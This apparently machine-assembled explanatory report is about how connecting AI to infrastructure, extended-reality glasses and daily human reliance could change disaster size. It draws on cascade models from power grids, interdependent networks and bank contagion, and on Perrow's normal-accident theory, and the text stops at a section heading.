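# How connecting AI to networks, extended reality and people changes the size of possible disasters

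## What integration means and how disaster size is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as parts of larger systems. Infrastructure operators use them to help run power and water networks, programmers let them write and install software, manufacturers build them into glasses and headsets, and many people use them for help throughout the day. Integration is how strongly an AI system is connected to other systems and to people. It matters for safety because faults can spread through these connections. A program that drafts letters can do far more damage when it is linked to the mail systems of ten thousand companies and free to send what it writes than when it runs on one unconnected computer, even if it is equally reliable in both settings.

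Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat the level of interconnectedness as a central factor in how far an AI failure spreads. They argue that more links create more ways for problems to pass from an AI system to its surroundings, and that an AI system in a closed setting likely poses less severe risks. They draw on research into power networks, markets and other complex systems, which gives reason to expect larger failures when AI is more connected, but they do not measure any such failures. They also treat interconnectedness as a single quantity, although a system can be strongly connected in one respect and hardly connected in another.

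### The five parts of integration

This report divides integration into five parts to distinguish systems that are connected in different ways. For example, a weather app reaches an enormous audience but can only inform it, while a program that controls the heating in one office block affects a few dozen people but acts on its own at any hour. The division draws on ideas in the literature, but it is a working one made for this report and not an established scale.

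| Part | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The number of systems or people that an AI system's output can affect | A navigation app that advises every driver in a city has more reach than the route planner of one taxi firm |
| Dependence | The share of a function that disappears when the AI system or the link to it fails | A clinic's AI telephone line goes down and the receptionists can answer only half the calls: dependence is one half |
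| Authority | What an AI system can change without a person's approval | An e-mail assistant that sends replies has more authority than one that drafts them |
| Speed | How quickly the output takes effect, set against the time people need to notice and step in | A pricing program can change every price in an online shop within seconds; a printed catalogue takes weeks |
| Sameness | The extent to which many users rely on one model, supplier or piece of software | Every flat in a building has a smart lock from the same maker |

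Kolt and colleagues emphasize the risk of many AI systems sharing the same underlying model. Training a large model is expensive, so developers adapt one general-purpose "foundation model" to many uses, and a minor defect in it can appear in all of them. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) also say that the dominance of a few models and datasets amplifies risk. Their assessment for the German Informatics Society concerns environmental harm. They trace systemic environmental risks mainly to AI's integration into social, economic and physical infrastructure, rather than to the electricity and water that AI itself consumes. They relied on a literature review and six interviews, so they can describe how such harm arises but not estimate its size.

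Authority has become more important with the spread of AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps. Authority can also grow informally. If a clerk approves an AI assistant's four hundred daily suggestions without reading them, the approval is a formality, whatever the office rules require. Speed is close to what accident theorists call tight coupling, in which one part's failure quickly affects the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

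### What AI connects to

The most familiar connection is between AI and networks and infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a malfunctioning AI system at a wastewater plant could discharge untreated effluent, harming human health and marine life. The second is a loop in which AI controls the water supply that cools the data centres on which AI systems run. A failure there could affect much more than the water company.

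AI can also connect to human perception through a headset or glasses that change what the wearer sees or hears. Any error then affects the world through the wearer's movements and decisions, even if no machine malfunctions in the usual sense. For example, a person might step off a kerb because the display hid a car.

Finally, people come to rely on AI for things they once did themselves, such as finding their way or writing a report. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) expects this reliance to deepen as assistants in eyewear take in everything the wearer sees and hears and offer guidance in the street, in shops and at work. He predicts that anyone without such eyewear will be at a cognitive disadvantage. If this bold forecast proves right, an outage would reduce what people are able to do as well as inconvenience them. Such glasses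 would also combine all of these connections in one product, since the assistant depends on a network, speaks into the wearer's ear and becomes a habit.

### Extended reality and ordinary smart glasses

Extended reality (XR) covers devices that replace or add to what a person sees and hears. In 1994, Paul Milgram and Fumio Kishino placed displays on a scale from a wholly real environment to a wholly virtual one, and this is still the usual way to sort them. Virtual reality (VR) is near the virtual end because the headset blocks out the room and shows a computer-generated place instead. Augmented reality (AR), which adds digital content to the wearer's view of the room, is near the real end.

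Researchers still disagree about what "mixed reality" means. Milgram and Kishino used the term for any display that combines real and virtual objects, including AR. *Immersive Multimedia Communication* (2025), a survey of XR streaming, limits it to the middle of the reality-virtuality continuum, where real and virtual objects interact. Skarbez, Smith and Whitton (2021), in *Revisiting Milgram and Kishino's Reality-Virtuality Continuum*, extend it to VR headsets, arguing that no headset controls the body's internal senses. In a simulated spacewalk, for example, the wearer still knows which way is down. *Beyond the 1D Reality-Virtuality Continuum* (2026) replaces the continuum with a two-dimensional scheme of seven XR types.

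*What is XR?* (Rauschnabel, Felix and colleagues, 2022) provides the most useful scheme for questions of safety, based on the literature and interviews with XR professionals. The scheme separates VR from AR by whether the physical surroundings remain a visible part of the experience. AR then ranges from "assisted reality", where a line of text or a symbol floats in view and looks plainly artificial, to "mixed reality", where, for example, a virtual vase seems to stand on a real table. Mixed reality has this narrower sense from here on.

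VR and AR also pose different physical dangers. A VR wearer can walk into furniture that the headset hides. AR can distract wearers or make them mistake a real object for a virtual one. A display can also remove things from view. Rauschnabel and colleagues describe glasses that would cover street advertising so convincingly that the wearer might not notice. They also expect people to use AR everywhere and for long periods, but VR for limited periods and mostly in safe places. An AR fault would therefore be more likely than a VR fault to happen while users are in traffic or working at a machine.

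Rosenberg draws a similar boundary based on whether a display changes the wearer's mental picture of the surroundings. Ordinary smart glasses and simple head-up displays annotate the wearer's view without changing that picture. A display that blends virtual objects into the scene does change it, so the wearer can confuse real objects with computer-generated ones. According to Rosenberg, early work at a US Air Force laboratory found that this blending depends more on consistency than on image quality. Virtual objects have to keep their place in the room, respond naturally when handled, and match in sight, sound and touch. A timing mismatch of as little as 70 milliseconds between the senses could spoil the effect.

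Most AI glasses on sale don't overlay digital content on the wearer's view. NDTV's *Meta Glasses Boom Despite Privacy Backlash And Bans* (2026) describes the popular models as essentially normal-looking glasses with built-in AI, cameras, microphones and speakers, but no information displayed in front of the eyes. They are a borderline case of XR because they add only to what the wearer hears.

Glasses without a display made up 96% of AI glasses shipments in the first half of 2026, and Meta accounted for 94% of those, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint reported in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (Horne, 2026). Meta's share of all smart glasses shipments was about 84%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker H1 2026 Update*. Glasses with AR displays are still rare because they cost more,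 weigh more and use less mature technology (FutureFive, *Meta dominates AI glasses market as shipments surge 263%*, 2026), although their shipments rose 449% in a year from a small base. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of about 13.6 million display-less glasses in 2026 and 27.3 million in 2030.

In this market, sameness is already high and reach is growing, but few devices can yet alter what wearers see. The figures count devices shipped, not devices in daily use, and a common manufacturer does not prove that every pair runs the same AI model.

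### Magnitude and frequency

Magnitude is the size of a disaster, measured in deaths, people affected, money lost or duration. Disasters often rank high on one measure and low on another. In December 2012, a faulty software update knocked out about 40% of Google's Gmail service worldwide, affecting a vast number of people but for only 18 minutes. The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people and led to some $3 billion in insurance claims. Combining the measures helps only a little. An outage that cuts power to ten million people for one hour and one that cuts power to 100,000 people for a hundred hours both total ten million person-hours, but in a cold winter the longer outage is far more likely to kill.

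Frequency is how often disasters happen. The number of disasters in a year multiplied by their average size gives the expected loss, which is the yearly toll averaged over a long run. It is useful for budgeting but a poor guide to the worst case, because frequent small failures and one rare catastrophe can have the same expected loss. Kolt and colleagues are concerned with rare catastrophes, which they call tail risks. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a tail risk, because most years would pass without one even if the risk were real.

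Measuring magnitude also requires deciding where one event ends. If a power cut stops a waterworks and the loss of water then closes a hospital, an analyst could record three modest failures or one large one. This report counts failures that follow from a single origin as one event.

### Cascades, common causes and fallbacks

A cascade occurs when the failure of one part causes others to fail in turn, with each failure weakening the system and making the next more likely. Power grids are the standard example. When a line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, and if they cannot carry it, they fail too and shift the load to others. Dobson, in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, calls this the main mechanism by which a small accident becomes a widespread failure of networked infrastructure.

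Cascades can cross from one kind of infrastructure to another. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how a winter storm in Texas in February 2021 disrupted natural gas production. The disruption then spread to gas-fired power generation, the wider electricity system, water distribution and the petrochemical industry. People died, the costs were extreme, and no single operator was responsible for the whole chain. Lewis and Petit warn of both cascading and escalating failures. In an escalating failure, one disruption worsens another that began separately, as when a telephone outage slows crews repairing storm damage.

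In a common-cause failure, many parts fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, or because one hazard strikes them all. The failure doesn't need to spread from one part to another. Fraunhofer's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a bridge collapse that blocks road traffic and inland shipping and cuts gas, power and telecommunication lines. The software equivalent is a faulty update that every customer installs on the same morning.

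Kolt and colleagues discuss defects in foundation models under the heading of cascading effects. By the definitions used here, such a defect produces a common-cause failure, because each application inherits it directly from the base model rather than from another application. Operators can sometimes stop a cascade by cutting links in time, but this does not help when many machines already contain the same flaw. Variety among the machines is better protection against that kind of failure.

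Both kinds of failure do less damage where there is a fallback, meaning a way to keep a function going, or restore it, without the failed system. Examples include a hospital's diesel generator, paper charts, cash in a till and an older version of a program that engineers can reinstall. A fallback lowers dependence and therefore the magnitude of a failure, even if the failure is just as frequent. It works only if it does not share the original fault, so a second AI system built on the same foundation model may be a poor substitute for the first. Staff may also be unable to carry out a manual procedure that no one has practised for years.

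### A hundred sites

Suppose that a hundred waterworks each rely on an AI controller. In the separate arrangement, each site has its own system, which has a 1% chance of failing each year, independently of the others. In the shared arrangement, all the sites use one supplier, whose service has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure stops every site.

If 100 sites run separate systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is 100 × 0.01, or one site a year. If all 100 depend on a shared supplier with the same 1% chance of failing, the expected loss is still one site a year, but a failure takes out all 100 sites together.

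| In any one year | Separate systems | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of sites lost | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing at least one site | About 63% | 1% |
| Chance of losing ten or more sites | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all hundred sites | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The last figure for separate systems is 0.01 to the power of 100. The shared supplier gives an average of 99 years in a hundred without a failure, so an official who looked only at how often something went wrong would prefer it, while one who had to plan for the worst year would prefer the separate systems.

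The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰ assumes that sites fail independently, so it should not be taken as a forecast. Real sites share weather, power lines and staff training even when they share no supplier, and even a small shared risk makes losing every site far more likely. If each site has a 0.9% chance a year of failing by itself, and there is a 0.1% chance a year of a fault that stops all hundred, the expected loss is still about one site a year, but the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 1,000.

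Other changes to the example favour integration. A large supplier may employ better engineers than a hundred small ones. If its service fails with probability 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a site, although the worst case is still the loss of every site. If staff can run eighty of the sites by hand, the worst case falls to twenty sites. However, harm may grow faster than the number of sites lost, which counts against integration. Neighbouring towns can send water tankers to one town without a supply, but not if every town has lost its own. Two arrangements that lose the same number of sites on average can therefore differ greatly in the number of deaths expected.

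The example varies only sameness. Greater reach, authority or speed could also help a cascade spread, making large failures both more common and larger. Connections can also help, since a neighbouring grid can supply power and a shared supplier can send one repair to every customer. We therefore need evidence to determine whether more integration of AI means larger disasters, smaller ones, or rarer and larger ones.

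## Mathematical models of spreading failure

The hundred waterworks in the example above either failed independently or all failed together. In many real failures, one site brings down another, but the chain stops before every site fails. Physicists, engineers and economists have built mathematical models of such cascades, mostly for power grids and banks. The models show how the amount of connection can change the size of a cascade, and which details determine whether more connection helps or harms, although they do not describe AI systems.

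### The branching process

The simplest model leaves out the layout of the network. It starts with one failure, and each failure causes an average of λ (lambda) further failures. If λ is 0.5, the first failure leads on average to half a failure in the next generation, a quarter in the one after that, and so on. The average total is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. A cascade therefore averages 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

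Connecting more systems raises λ, which in the simplest case is the number of systems that rely on each system, multiplied by the chance that its failure brings down any given one of them. Each added dependant increases the average cascade more when λ is already close to 1. If the chance is 10% and each system has five dependants, λ is 0.5, and adding a sixth raises the average cascade from 2 failures to 2.5. With eight dependants, λ is 0.8, and adding a ninth raises the average from 5 failures to 10.

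A tenth dependant raises λ to exactly 1. Each generation is then as large, on average, as the one before, so the sum of these averages grows without limit. Every cascade still ends, but a few are so large that the average size is infinite. This is an extreme case of a heavy tail, a distribution in which very large events are rare but account for much of the total. When λ is above 1, some cascades would continue until nothing was left to break. At λ = 1.1, about 18% would do so.

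The table gives the chance of a large cascade, assuming that each failure causes a random number of further failures (Poisson-distributed with mean λ) and that the network is unlimited in size.

| λ | Average number of failures | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of 10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | About 2 in 100 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1% | 0.17% |
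| 1 | No finite average | 8.0% | 0.8% |

As λ rises, ordinary cascades change much less than the worst case does. At λ = 0.5, 79% of cascades stop after one or two failures, and at λ = 0.99 about 51% still do. Someone who judged the system by its typical incidents could easily miss a thousandfold increase in the worst case.

*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) estimated this model's parameters from a utility's records of power line outages. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) puts λ at 0.28, so each initial outage leads to an average of about 1.4 outages, including itself. Although this λ is well below 1, cascading roughly doubled the chance of losing more than one line and made losing more than five about ten times as likely.

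A single value of λ can also understate the risk. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage* (2018) reports that the tendency to spread rises as a cascade goes on. The curve that best fits the outage records implies that about 17% of cascades get past the first generation, 38% of these get past the second, and 52% of those get past the third. Earlier failures presumably weaken the system, making further spread more likely. Counting only one kind of failure also understates the risk. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) tracks failed lines, lost load and isolated substations together in simulated blackouts, and finds the system closer to the critical point than any one of these measures suggests.

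### Two networks that need each other

The branching process does not represent which parts are connected to which, so it cannot show what happens when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) analyzed this case in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Their motivating example was a power network whose stations need a communication network's computers for control, while those computers need electricity from the stations.

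A single network can be modelled as a large number of nodes, such as power stations, linked at random. If some nodes are then removed at random, most of the survivors remain joined in one large cluster, called the giant component, while the others end up in small fragments. In this model, a node works only if it belongs to the giant component. As more nodes are removed, the giant component shrinks smoothly, and it vanishes when the surviving share of nodes falls to one divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, part of the network keeps working until three quarters of the nodes have been removed.

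Now take two such networks, A and B, and give every node in A one partner in B. Neither partner can work without the other. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Random failures remove some nodes from A, and their partners in B stop working.
2. The losses split A into a giant component and small fragments, and the nodes in the fragments stop working too.
3. The partners of those nodes fail in B. Because B has different wiring, their loss breaks off a different set of fragments.
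4. The nodes in B's fragments take down their partners in A, and the process repeats until no more fragments break off or nothing is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that a pair of random networks with the same average number of links per node breaks up when the surviving share of nodes falls to 2.4554 divided by that average. With four links per node, the threshold is about 0.61, so the pair can lose only about 39% of its nodes before it collapses, whereas the single network can lose 75%.

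How a network collapses matters as much as the threshold at which it collapses. The next table shows results from their equations for networks with four links per node.

| Share of nodes that survive the initial damage | Share still working in a single network | Share still working in a dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
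| 25% | 0% | 0% |

About 31% of the nodes in the pair still work just above the threshold, and none work just below it. Physicists call this sudden drop a first-order transition, like water boiling, and the single network's smooth decline a second-order transition. An operator of the single network would have some warning because performance would get steadily worse, but in the dependent pair, a little more damage can turn a partial failure into a total one.

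The collapse might also take people by surprise, because it slows down before it speeds up. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial damage, the working share falls to 53%, then to 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. For several steps after that, it falls by only about one and a half percentage points at a time, and the cascade seems to be ending. Then the losses speed up again, and nothing is left by about the fifteenth step. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, a review of the field, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) suggest that a small amount of help during the slow stage could stop the cascade. Someone would first have to recognise that the cascade was not ending by itself.

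A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well because the hubs hold it together. Buldyrev and colleagues found the reverse for pairs of networks that depend on each other. For the same average number of links, a pair is more fragile when the links are spread more unevenly among the nodes. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly linked node in the other, which breaks off easily and causes the hub to fail.

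The initial damage in this model can come from anything, including a common-cause failure. Sameness therefore adds to the danger from dependence. If 40% of the nodes in A ran the same faulty software and failed together, the loss would be just enough to bring down the pair, although each network by itself would survive it. (The formula strictly applies to damage that strikes at random, so this assumes that the users of that software are scattered evenly through the network.)

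### Partial dependence

Few real systems depend on each other completely. Some power stations, for example, can run for a time without remote control. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore let only a fraction of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The remaining nodes can keep working when nodes in the other network fail, like sites with a working fallback.

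When a smaller fraction of nodes depends on the other network, failure becomes gradual instead of abrupt. In one simulation of two networks, A and B, with 800,000 nodes each, the networks collapsed abruptly when 70% of A's nodes depended on B and 60% of B's depended on A. The decline was gradual when only 20% of A's nodes depended on B, even though 75% of B's depended on A. If every node in B depends on A and the networks have enough links, the calculated change from abrupt to gradual failure comes when about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. Below that level, B can still gradually lose all its working nodes, but a core of A's nodes keeps working.

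This result gives a reason to look at dependence in both directions. An AI service that needs electricity is an ordinary customer of the grid, but if the grid also cannot run without the AI service, the two form a dangerous loop. In this model, breaking most of the links in one direction can be enough to prevent a sudden collapse. Cascades can still occur, since Parshani and colleagues found that even weakly dependent networks break up through repeated rounds of failure.

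Valdez and colleagues report that making the most connected nodes independent protects a pair of networks much more than doing the same for an equal number of random nodes, because the most connected nodes tend to keep the rest connected. On this reasoning, a utility that can afford only a few manual control rooms would put them at its largest hubs.

This reassurance may not hold when the model includes geography. Parshani's networks have no distances, so any node may link to any other. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) replaces them with square grids, in which each node links only to its nearest neighbours, as in a street plan. A single grid breaks up when the surviving share of nodes falls to about 0.59, and a fully dependent pair at about 0.83. More worryingly, the collapse is abrupt at any level of dependence above zero, so a partial fallback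 never makes it gradual. This result assumes that a node's partner can be anywhere in the other network. According to the review by Valdez and colleagues, the decline becomes gradual again if all partners are within about eight steps of each other. Waterworks that rely on nearby substations may therefore fail more gradually than those that rely on data centres on another continent.

Distance also means that, in some of these spatial models, a single hole above a critical size spreads outwards until it has destroyed the whole system, while a slightly smaller hole does not spread. The critical size does not depend on how large the system is, so a bigger network is no better protected.

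### Links that absorb load

In the models so far, links between networks only spread failure. Real operators build such links because they are useful, for instance to borrow power from a neighbour. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) included this benefit in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* by modelling overload instead of dependence.

The sandpile is a standard model of spreading failure. Grains of sand, which stand for load, fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node with too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, and some of the neighbours may topple in turn. A small proportion of the grains disappears as they move, so the network never fills up. A node with more links can hold more sand, so a new grain is less likely to topple it, but it sends out more grains when it does topple. In a single network these effects cancel out, and λ stays at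 1 however many links there are. λ therefore depends on whether nodes can hold more sand as they gain neighbours, as well as on the number of links.

Brummitt and colleagues then joined two networks of 2,000 nodes each. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load. Beyond 7.5%, large cascades became more common again. Load from the neighbour's own cascades could cross more easily, and each new link added capacity, so the system held more load to feed a cascade. The researchers also applied the model to two neighbouring power grids in the southeastern United States, which have eight links between them. The largest cascades in one of these grids shrank as the number of links rose from none to 8 and then to 16.

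The number of links that is best for one network may not be best for both. When the researchers treated the two networks as one system, the largest cascades grew modestly with every added link. Most of the growth came from the extra capacity, since the largest cascades hardly changed when the researchers rerouted existing links across the boundary instead of adding new ones. Small cascades also became more frequent. A grid owner who feared only a disaster in their own grid would therefore want some links, while a government that feared a disaster across both grids might want fewer.

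The two owners might also disagree about how many links to have. In a simulation with networks of unequal capacity, the weaker network did best with links at about 5% of its nodes and the stronger one at about 30%. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race, with each grid adding capacity to protect itself from its neighbour. The exact percentages are specific to the sandpile model and should not guide anyone who is connecting AI systems. The more useful finding is that a link can carry load away as well as bring failures in, and that adding links can change which effect is larger.

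### Integration and diversification among banks

Economists have found a similar mixture of effects in finance, where one bank's failure causes losses at the banks that lent to it. Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, separate two ways of being more connected. Diversification is how many others each organisation deals with, and integration is how much it depends on them. They use "integration" more narrowly than the previous section does, in a sense close to what this report calls dependence. Increasing either one can make a cascade larger or smaller.

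An invented example shows how this can happen. Twelve banks each lend a total of 30 to others in the group, and each can absorb a loss of 8 before it fails. Lending is mutual, and a failed bank repays nothing. In the first arrangement, the banks lend in pairs. In the second, each lends to three others, so that all twelve form one network. In the third, each lends to all eleven others.

| Each bank lends to | Loss to each lender when one borrower fails | Banks lost after one initial failure | Banks lost after three initial failures |
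|---|---|---|---|
| 1 other | 30 | 2 | Up to 6 |
| 3 others | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 11 others | 2.7 | 1 | 12 |

A single failure does the most damage when banks have a moderate number of partners. Banks in separate pairs cannot pass the failure on to the rest, and a bank with eleven partners loses little when one fails. With three partners each, banks are connected enough for the failure to spread throughout the network, and each loss is still large enough to make a bank fail. Elliott and colleagues likewise find that diversification first connects the network so that cascades can spread, and later insures its members against one another's failures. Pacific Standard's *To Protect Against Meltdowns, Banks Must Map Financial Interconnections*, an account of their study for general readers, also explains that firms with stakes in only a few others are very sensitive to those few, but that failures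 do not spread far.

Smaller loans make the banks less dependent on one another. If each bank in the middle arrangement lends 20 instead of 30, one failure costs each lender only 6.7, and the cascade never starts. But a bank that lends less keeps more of its money in its own projects, so it loses more when those projects go wrong and is more likely to be the first to fail. Elliott and colleagues identify this trade-off for integration, and they illustrate their model with data on European countries' holdings of one another's debt.

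The last column of the table shows that the size of the shock matters. When each bank lends to all eleven others, one failure brings down no other bank, but three bring down all the rest, because three losses of 2.7 exceed the 8 that a bank can absorb. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) prove a similar result in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Dense connections make a financial system more stable when shocks are small enough, but spread the damage when shocks exceed a certain size.

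For AI, the advice to "use several suppliers" may therefore be right or wrong, depending on whether a firm can substitute one for another. Using three AI services instead of one gives a firm a fallback if it can switch between them, but adds two more points of failure if its work stops when any one of them fails.

### The objection from grid physics

Many power engineers distrust models that consist only of nodes and links. When a power line fails, its current redistributes over all the parallel routes according to the laws of Ohm and Kirchhoff, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Operators and automatic controls then adjust generators or disconnect customers. A model that includes none of this could be wrong about where a failure spreads and how big it gets.

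In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack compared two ways of estimating the damage from removing nodes from a power grid. They used a standard test network and 40 areas of the grid that serves the eastern United States and Canada, with about 29,000 nodes in total across those areas. The first method counts how many generators the remaining nodes can still reach, which requires only a map of the grid. The second simulates the blackout, including electrical flows, lines that disconnect when overloaded, and controls that rebalance supply and demand.

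On average, the two measures moved in the same direction, but they often differed for individual failures. Their correlation was 0.48 across all the simulations and only 0.21 when the nodes failed at random, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Many disturbances that reduced the map-based measure by less than 10% caused very large blackouts, so that measure can understate a danger as well as overstate it. However, Hines and colleagues only compared two models, and their electrical simulation was itself a simplification.

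Outage records support their point about distance. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) traced 14 years of outages at a North American utility and sorted them into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation of outages. In the cascades that spread, only 17% of the steps went to a neighbouring line, while 23% were repeat failures of the same line and 60% went to lines farther away. Half of the steps covered more than 100 miles of network.

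Accounting for physics can even reverse the conclusion that connection makes failures worse. Hines, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues later simulated the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes, joined to a communication network in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014). They knocked out 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes that had a communication link. In a version of the Buldyrev model, every additional link made the failures worse, so having no links was best.

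They then added power flows and let the communication network do its job, which is to report overloads to a control centre and send back instructions. The results depended on what happened when communication failed:

- In an "ideal" design, the communication equipment had reliable batteries and kept going through a power cut. More links made the grid safer.
- In a "non-ideal" design, the equipment could fail when its local power supply did. More links still made the grid safer.
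- In a "vulnerable" design, the loss of a communication node immediately shut down the generators and customers at the same place. More links made the grid less safe.

Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable design as extreme and contrary to industry practice, but it is the design that most resembles the mutual dependence in Buldyrev's model. This suggests that the disagreement is more about what a link does than about mathematics. Connection can reduce the size of disasters if losing a link only means that operators lose some information and control, but can increase it if losing the link stops the function itself. The same distinction applies between an AI system that advises a grid operator and one that the grid cannot run without.

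Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, concede much of this. They write that the grid and its control system appeared in the original work "as an illustration only" and that the model cannot be applied to them directly. A real grid does not need one giant component, and splitting it into separate islands can be a good way to stop a cascade. They also agree that extra control systems make a grid more robust if their failure leaves the power stations running.

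They defend simple models as a way to show what kinds of behaviour are possible and what mechanism produces them. A realistic simulation of one grid needs so many technical details that it is hard to tell which of them caused the result. They add that the mechanism has a basis in fact, because failures of computerised control systems have often played a crucial part in catastrophic blackouts.

In the original model, a failed node stays failed, but newer models include repair. Valdez and colleagues describe a version in which repair crews restore pairs of nodes at the edge of the working core while the cascade continues. Above a certain rate of repair, the system recovers completely. In other versions, there is a best moment to begin repairs. The models still largely leave out human operators who misread the situation or make it worse.

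The defence is reasonable, but it limits how the models can be used. A threshold such as 0.61 is a property of an idealised random network, and waterworks and AI companies should not expect to find it in their own systems. Even the distribution of blackout sizes can depend on a programming choice, which is a serious weakness when the question is how large disasters could be. According to the same review, grid models that disconnect one overloaded line at a time produce cascades of all sizes, with a heavy tail, while models that disconnect every overloaded line at once tend to produce either small blackouts or huge ones, with few in between.

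### Quantities to measure for AI

Applying these models to AI would require numbers for specific systems. The most important ones correspond fairly closely to the parts of integration.

| Quantity in the models | What it would mean for AI | Part of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | How many systems or people use an AI system's output, and which ones | Reach |
| Chance that a failure crosses a link | How often a faulty output gets past the checks at the other end and causes a new fault | Authority |
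| Share of dependent nodes | How much of a function stops without the AI system, and how much of the AI system stops without that function | Dependence |
| Size of the initial damage | How many users one flaw or outage affects at the same moment | Sameness |
| Time between steps, compared with repair time | Whether people can disconnect or restore a system before the next one fails | Speed |
| Spare capacity | How much extra work staff or rival services could take on during an outage | Dependence |

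A company can count the programs that call on an AI service, and it can measure its dependence by switching the service off for an hour in a planned test. Spare capacity is harder to measure because it depends on what everyone else does. If a large AI provider failed and its customers all turned to the same competitor, the competitor might fail as well, even if each customer's fallback had looked adequate when that customer tested it alone.

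In most of the models, a node either works or does not, but an AI system can keep running while producing wrong answers. Systems that receive those answers may pass them on, correct them or ignore them. The chance that a failure crosses a link, λ, could therefore be very different for an outage and an error in the same network. Experiments can estimate how often errors pass between AI agents, but the result would apply only to the agents, tasks and checks tested.

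Estimating λ from real AI incidents would require records like those of the power companies, which gave Dobson and colleagues the time of every outage to the minute. They started a new cascade after any gap of an hour or more, since operators usually finish their actions within an hour. Within a cascade, they started a new generation after a gap of more than a minute, since automatic protection acts faster than that. Researchers would have to find suitable intervals for AI, where one agent may act on another's mistake within seconds, while a wrong figure in a planning document may do no harm for months. Timing alone also can't distinguish a cascade from a common-cause failure. Two power lines may fail ten minutes apart because one overloaded the other or because the same storm hit both. Similarly, AI agents that share a model may fail close together without one causing the other to fail.

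A practical advantage of the branching process is that researchers can estimate λ from small, frequent incidents instead of waiting for a catastrophe. But the estimate has to be precise. If researchers know only that λ lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the average cascade could be anywhere from about 7 to 20 failures, and the size of the largest cascades is far more uncertain. The power-line records also show λ rising as a cascade goes on. If AI systems behave the same way, a value estimated from minor incidents would be too low for major ones.

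## Accident theory applied to AI

Sociologists and engineers who study accidents pay close attention to human operators, whom the mathematical models mostly leave out. Since the 1980s they have debated whether good design and management can make any hazardous system safe, or whether some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the pessimistic answer in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his summary of that accident: "the system caused the accident, not the operators".

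Perrow's argument starts from two properties of a system, tight coupling and interactive complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unexpected ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Nuclear plants have both properties, while dams have only tight coupling and universities have only interactive complexity.

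In a complex system, small failures that would be harmless separately sometimes combine in a way that no designer foresaw. The operators see confusing signs and misunderstand what is happening. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before they can correct their mistake. Designers cannot test every combination, so Perrow concluded that some accidents of this kind are bound to happen. He called them "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

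Each added safety device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal, and both failed.

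A company that uses one AI model to check another could make the same mistake. Staff who trust the checker may stop checking the output themselves, even though two models built on the same base model can have the same flaw.

Perrow also doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, summarise his reasoning that central control makes a system simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while local control loosens the coupling but adds complexity. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, concluded that some complex systems with catastrophic potential are "just too dangerous to exist".

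### High-reliability organisations

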